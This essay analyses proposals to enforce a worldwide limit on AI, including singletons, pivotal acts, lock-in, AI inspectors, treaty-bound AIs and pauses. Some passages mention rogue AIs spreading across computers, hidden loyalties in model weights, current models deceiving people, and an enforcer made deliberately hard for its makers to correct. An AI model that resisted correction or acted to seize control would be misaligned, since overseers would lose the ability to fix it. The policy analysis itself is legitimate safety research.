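In his 2006 essay *What Is a Singleton?*, Nick Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. This agency can prevent threats to its supremacy and control the most important features of its territory. A singleton might be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine. It could solve problems that competing states cannot, such as getting all of them to give up the same weapon. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom argued that the first project to build a superintelligence might gain enough advantage to form a singleton by itself.

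Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, gave a bleak version of the durability argument in his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI about as capable as people at most cognitive tasks. Yudkowsky expected weaker and weaker actors, with smaller and smaller shares of the world's computing power, to become able to build an AGI that destroys the world. He argued that if the most powerful actors all held back, they would only delay this, unless progress in both hardware and software stopped everywhere. He therefore thought the first project to align an AGI would have to use it for a "pivotal act", something drastic enough to stop everyone else from building a dangerous one. To show roughly how powerful the system would have to be, he gave the example of an AGI that builds microscopic machines to melt the world's GPUs, though he didn't recommend doing this.

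Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the pivotal act, also thought that nobody knew how to align such a system. So in a 2023 article for Time magazine he instead called for a worldwide ceiling on training compute, which governments would enforce and would lower as algorithms improved.

In *AGI and Lock-in*, also from 2022, Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman concluded that an institution run by AGI systems could probably keep pursuing the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps trillions. They argued only that this is feasible, not that it is likely.

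Human institutions change over time because members die, successors reinterpret the rules and rivals seize power. Digital systems can avoid much of this. Suppose an institution stores its rules as a billion bits in 31 separate places, each copy of a bit has a 1 percent chance of going wrong in a year, and a majority vote repairs the errors every year. A bit is lost only if at least 16 of its copies fail in the same year, so the first loss would take hundreds of trillions of years on average. This assumes that the copies fail independently, so they would have to be far apart.

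Preserving the text of the rules is easier than preserving their meaning, since courts can change what an old constitution means without altering a word. An AGI-run institution could also store the systems that interpret the rules, and consult the original versions whenever later ones seemed to have drifted. The remaining danger is an outside attack. Finnveden and his colleagues think the institution could survive one if most of the world's economic and military powers agreed to set it up and gave it the means to defend itself.

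More recent writers would use a lead in AI to impose a limit on others. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that the United States should reach superintelligence first, with enough of a lead to use some of it for work on safety. Once China could see that it had lost, the United States would offer it a share of the benefits in return for accepting a nonproliferation regime. Aschenbrenner considered an earlier treaty too unstable, because whoever broke it might quickly gain a decisive advantage. In his plan, a government that has superintelligence enforces the limit, so people would still choose the rules.

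### How would it enforce a limit?

An AI enforcer could inspect far more computers than people can. Suppose a billion computers each sent 10,000 tokens of activity records a day to an AI inspector with 100 billion parameters. At two operations per parameter for each token, reading everything would take

10^9 × 10^4 × 2 × 10^11 = 2 × 10^24 operations a day

About 58,000 H100s could do this at 40 percent of their peak speed, which is 0.3 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. The inspector could delete innocent records immediately, without any person seeing them. Getting honest records from people who want to hide something would be harder than reading them. A superintelligence might design chips that nobody could tamper with, or infer a hidden project from small inconsistencies in purchases, electricity use and travel, but nobody can test this yet.

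An aligned superintelligence could also make treaties harder to break. Two rival states could jointly build an AI system with the treaty among its goals, and each could hold a copy to check the other's. If neither could change the system alone, they would not have to trust each other's future leaders. But each would have to be sure the other had not hidden a loyalty to its own side in the weights.

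An enforcer wouldn't have to find every illegal cluster if its defences could repair software within minutes, detect new viruses early and contain a rogue AI before it spread.

These defences would depend partly on the enforcer having more chips than an evader, an advantage that could last even after everyone had the same algorithms. Suppose the enforcer controls 10 million H100-equivalents, half of the 2025 stock of AI chips, and an evader has 16. The enforcer can run about 600,000 times as many copies of an equally good model. A new algorithm that made every chip a thousand times more useful would not change that ratio. The advantage would help most in contests where doing more work improves the result, such as searching for software flaws. It would help much less against an engineered virus, or against a rogue system that took over millions of other computers before anyone noticed.

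A superintelligence could enforce limits on AI without controlling everything else people do. A commenter on *AI 161 Part 2: Every Debate on AI* imagines one that forbids people to build others like it but otherwise leaves them a great deal of freedom. The commenter would still hesitate to say that humans remained in control. Whether such an enforcer could be legitimate is a separate question. According to Exame's *A IA pode ficar mais inteligente que os humanos* (2026), Dario Amodei says that safer or more efficient decisions would not justify giving up democratic legitimacy.

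Melting the world's GPUs, Yudkowsky's example of a pivotal act, would be a single act rather than permanent supervision. It would stop AI development at once, but people could build new factories, so it would only buy time unless someone kept watching.

### Is there a floor under the cost?

If the compute needed to train a dangerous model stopped falling soon enough, human inspectors could enforce a limit indefinitely. For example, if training one always took at least 10^26 FLOP, a cluster of sixteen H100s would need 500 years to do it.

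Physics limits how efficient chips can become, but that limit is probably too far off to help enforcement much. Anson Ho, Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu estimated in 2023 that ordinary silicon chips could become roughly 200 times more energy-efficient before reaching their limits. A single chip that drew as much power as an H100 could then perform about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP in a year, more than twice the threshold for the ban in the MIRI draft. New kinds of hardware might be more efficient still.

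The human brain gives a rough idea of how little compute AI might need as algorithms improve. Joseph Carlsmith estimated in a 2020 report that 10^15 operations a second are more likely than not enough to match the brain, though the true figure could easily be a hundred times higher or lower. Thirty years of learning at that speed would take about 10^24 operations, which sixteen H100s could perform in five years. The comparison leaves out evolution, which produced much of the brain's design before any learning began, and engineers may never learn to copy the result. But it gives little reason to expect that the minimum compute will be high enough to keep dangerous AI out of reach of small groups.

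A practical floor on costs is more plausible. Good data may run out, or further progress may require experiments too large to hide. Governments might also restrain the research itself, which could make a few years' progress take decades. None of this disproves the first premise in the very long run, but it makes it much less certain that costs will fall far enough in the next few decades, when people would have to decide whether to build an enforcer.

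### Can anyone build the enforcer safely and first?

Using an aligned superintelligence to enforce the limit requires building the very system that the limit is supposed to prevent. If developers don't know how to align a superintelligence, trying to build the enforcer could cause the catastrophe that the limit is meant to avert. Scher and colleagues report that many experts put the chance that AI causes human extinction at around 10 percent, and say that even this would be unacceptable. If everyone knew how to align a superintelligence and did so, there would be much less need for an enforcer. The plan makes most sense when one careful developer can build an aligned superintelligence and others can't or won't.

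An enforcer would also have to be aligned to an unusually high standard. A company that finds a fault in an ordinary model can retrain or withdraw it. But people would deliberately make the enforcer hard to change, since a dictator or saboteur might otherwise disable it, and the same protection could stop its makers from correcting an honest mistake. The methods that Finnveden and his colleagues describe would preserve a badly chosen goal just as reliably as a good one. Letting the makers shut down or revise the system for the first few decades would reduce this danger, but its enemies would then know to attack the makers.

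The leading project would have little time, because American companies have recently been only about six months ahead of Chinese ones. It would have to build the system, check that it was aligned and extend its enforcement across the world before a competitor built its own. Each month spent on safety tests would shorten that lead, unless the competitor had also agreed to slow down. A superintelligence might work extremely fast, but installing sensors or replacing a billion computers would still take time.

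A state that expects a rival to gain permanent control over it through superintelligence has a strong reason to sabotage the rival's project first, through cyberattacks or strikes on its data centres. Announcing that the winner will enforce a limit on everyone else would strengthen that reason. A secret project might avoid sabotage, but frontier training currently takes very large sites, which are hard to hide, and a project without outside scrutiny would be harder to keep safe.

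### Could a weaker AI do the job?

Much of the work described above doesn't obviously require superintelligence. Existing models can read code, compare records and classify satellite images. Governments could use them for inspections under human command, and improve them within the limits they agree on.

A limit that works also restricts the AI available to evaders. If nobody may train a model beyond a certain level, inspectors can run the best permitted models on far more chips than an evader has, so they don't need superintelligence to keep up with evaders who lack it. They might need it if an evader built a much better model, but the limit would already have failed by then.

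In 2012, Ben Goertzel proposed an intermediate design, the AI nanny. It would be only somewhat more intelligent than people, but it would have access to worldwide surveillance and control many robots. Its main job would be to delay full superintelligence until people understood it better, and it would have to give up control within about 200 years. Aligning it would be easier than aligning a permanent superintelligent ruler. But a system that can run a world police force is still extremely dangerous if its goals are wrong, and whoever controls it could use it for other purposes.

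Inspectors less capable than a superintelligence might not recognise a completely new algorithm as dangerous, especially if it looked like ordinary mathematics, and they could inspect only the places people let them into. A superintelligence might miss fewer such algorithms, but it would also need people to let it in, unless it could force its way in or infer what was happening from outside. While the important clusters are large, better access would probably help inspectors more than greater intelligence.

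### Build it now or wait?

Whether to build a superintelligence now or wait depends on how risky it would be to build now, how much safer it would become, and how likely the limit is to fail in the meantime. A limit with a constant 1 percent chance of failing each year has an 82 percent chance of lasting 20 years, a 37 percent chance of lasting 100, and practically no chance of lasting 1,000. A human-run limit can therefore be a good way to gain a few decades even if it is a poor permanent arrangement.

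Call *p*₀ the risk of catastrophe if the most careful developer builds a superintelligence now, *p*₁ the risk if it builds one after years of alignment research, and *p*ₑ the risk if the limit fails and a reckless evader builds one first. If *F* is the chance that the limit fails during those years, then

risk of waiting = *F* × *p*ₑ + (1 − *F*) × *p*₁

Waiting is safer as long as

*F* < (*p*₀ − *p*₁) / (*p*ₑ − *p*₁)

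The table applies this to a wait of 20 years. Its numbers are invented, to show how much the answer depends on them.

| Belief about alignment | Risk now | Risk after 20 years | Risk from an evader | Waiting is safer if the limit's yearly chance of failing is below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately hard, and research helps | 20% | 5% | 80% | 1.1% |
| Very hard, but research helps | 90% | 5% | 95% | 13% |
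| Moderately hard, and research helps little | 20% | 18% | 80% | 0.16% |

People who agree entirely about chips, algorithms and inspections could still disagree about what to do. Someone who expects nearly any superintelligence built today to kill everyone should prefer even a very poorly enforced limit to none, while someone who thinks a careful company would probably succeed, and would learn little from twenty more years, should worry more about whoever evades the limit.

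The calculation is probably slightly biased against waiting. If a coalition saw its limit beginning to fail in the fifteenth year, it could build its own superintelligence then, with fifteen more years of research to draw on. The calculation also depends on the developer who builds now winning the race and stopping everyone else. But a coalition might not notice the failure, and automated research could let an evader get far ahead before anyone responded.

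### Why detection deters less as AGI nears

A government that breaks an agreement must usually fear punishment once the others find out. It has less to fear if it expects to reach AGI before the punishment has much effect. RAND's *Can AGI Rivals Hold Back?*, an October 2026 report by Tobias Sytsma and Alvin Moon, examines this with a game-theoretic model of two rival states.

In the first stage of the model, each state decides how closely to oversee its own AI industry, beyond what it would want for domestic reasons. A state that doesn't know what its own companies are doing can't prove that it is keeping an agreement. In the second stage, which lasts until AGI arrives, the states repeatedly choose whether to comply, race openly or cheat in secret. As they come to believe that AGI is near, they expect to have less time to punish each other, so verification deters less.

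A simplified example shows why. Suppose AGI has a probability *h* of arriving in any month, so that the expected wait is 1/*h* months. A state that cheats gains an advantage worth *G*. With probability *q* its rival finds out and imposes sanctions that cost the cheater *L* a month until AGI arrives. Sanctions deter cheating if

*q* × *L* / *h* > *G*

Let *L* be 1 and *G* be 20. If *h* is 1 percent, the sanctions last 100 months on average, and a 20 percent chance of detection (*q* = 0.2) is just enough to remove the incentive to cheat. If *h* is 10 percent, they last only 10 months on average, and even certain detection (*q* = 1) isn't enough, so better sensors alone can't remove the incentive.

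In that situation, only a consequence that continues after AGI arrives might still deter a cheater. If a state caught cheating also lost 30 units later, the expected penalty at *h* = 10 percent would rise to 40*q*, and a detection chance above 50 percent would again be enough to deter it. One possibility is a promise to share the benefits of AGI only with states that kept the agreement. RAND recommends developing such arrangements early, while ordinary punishment can still back them up.

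A state with AGI may no longer need to keep its promises. Perhaps the best argument for giving an aligned system some part in enforcement is that a jointly built AI could reliably carry out a treaty. It would only have to make sure that the winner of the race to AGI kept its promises, not rule the world. But the states would have to build the system before it was needed, and trust it before either knew who would win.

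Fear of a catastrophe also deters some cheating in the model, since a state that causes one expects to suffer too. This fear does less to deter a state that mainly wants to reach AGI first. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, in *The New Indian Express*, describes a related two-player model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one outcome, the leader pauses while the follower sprints to overtake it. According to the article, this outcome disappears when the follower becomes more afraid of losing control of AI, but not when it gets fewer chips.

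These are theoretical models, and nobody has estimated their most important quantities. They do suggest that a limit that keeps AGI decades away also keeps the threat of punishment credible. If covert progress brings AGI closer, the limit becomes harder to enforce just as a violation becomes most dangerous. Governments that want a human-run limit would therefore do better to start while AGI still seems far off.

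### Other ways a limit could end

MIRI's researchers would keep the limit until people know how to build superintelligence safely. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025, signed by tens of thousands of people, that calls for a prohibition on building superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be safe and controllable. They say the prohibition must be global. They estimate that an agreement between the United States and China alone would probably last only a couple of years before another country caught up.

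During a halt, researchers would have to solve alignment without building the systems they want to align. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei says that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He thinks extra time would be very useful now because today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks. This suggests that a halt could also be productive, although methods that work on current models may still fail on a superintelligence.

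Even after researchers had solved alignment, a careless developer could ignore the solution, so enforcement could still be needed. MIRI's plan is compatible with eventually giving that job to an AI. It differs from the race to superintelligence mainly in that people would learn how to build an aligned enforcer before trying to build one.

A permanent ban would be an attempt to limit AI without relying on an aligned superintelligence. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders have proposed a bill to outlaw superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*. Andrea Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion for an international prohibition backed by sanctions, export controls and intelligence work. He sees no technical solution in sight for keeping people in control of a superintelligence.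 But he concedes that within a few years, building one might take so few resources that monitoring becomes impossible.

If that happened, a law without an end date would stop working. Supporters hope that a first ban would lead to others, because a government that had publicly decided to prevent superintelligence would keep closing loopholes. But the bans would have to survive every change of government, and a country that regretted joining might restart with much cheaper methods than it had when it stopped.

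Governments could also build advanced AI together. In 2023, Jason Hausenloy, Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a multinational consortium that would be the only institution allowed to develop it. Member states would enforce a moratorium on everyone else and share the benefits. A joint project removes much of the pressure to cut corners and gives its members less reason to sabotage it. It could also take longer over safety than a project with a six-month lead. But it would still have to solve alignment, keep its weights secret and prevent members from secretly using its discoveries at home. Until it finished, the moratorium would rely on the same inspections as any other ban.

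Amodei would instead slow frontier AI development without stopping it. His September essay proposes that every leading company give independent evaluators the same access as an employee, that companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and that their governments seek an agreement with China. He believes that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. The New Indian Express describes four levels of possible cooperation with China, from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause. It objects that outsiders cannot see how fast a company's AI is improving itself, whereas satellites could count the missiles limited by earlier arms treaties.

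In November, Amodei proposed a legal waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company could use a powerful new model to develop its successor. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) objects that Anthropic has voluntarily adopted only 14 days. He assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude will take AI to a decisive level of capability. Six waits of 14 days total 12 weeks, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, close to what Amodei says he wants. The real delay would be shorter, because researchers could keep using older models while they waited.

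A waiting period of this kind would not prevent anyone from building superintelligence. To protect against careless developers, Amodei relies on careful ones having better AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he expects well-built systems to be among the best defenses against those that people build carelessly or misuse. This approach divides enforcement among many systems and leaves people in charge of them. It works only if those systems are aligned and can together contain one that isn't.

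Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because an authoritarian state might get ahead. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this concern doesn't settle what to do if every relevant country would pause too. He asks Amodei whether he would support an indefinite pause in that case. Amodei's other reasons, that AI has great benefits and that companies can build it safely, would still apply, but Mowshowitz finds no explanation in Amodei's essay of why he believes the second.
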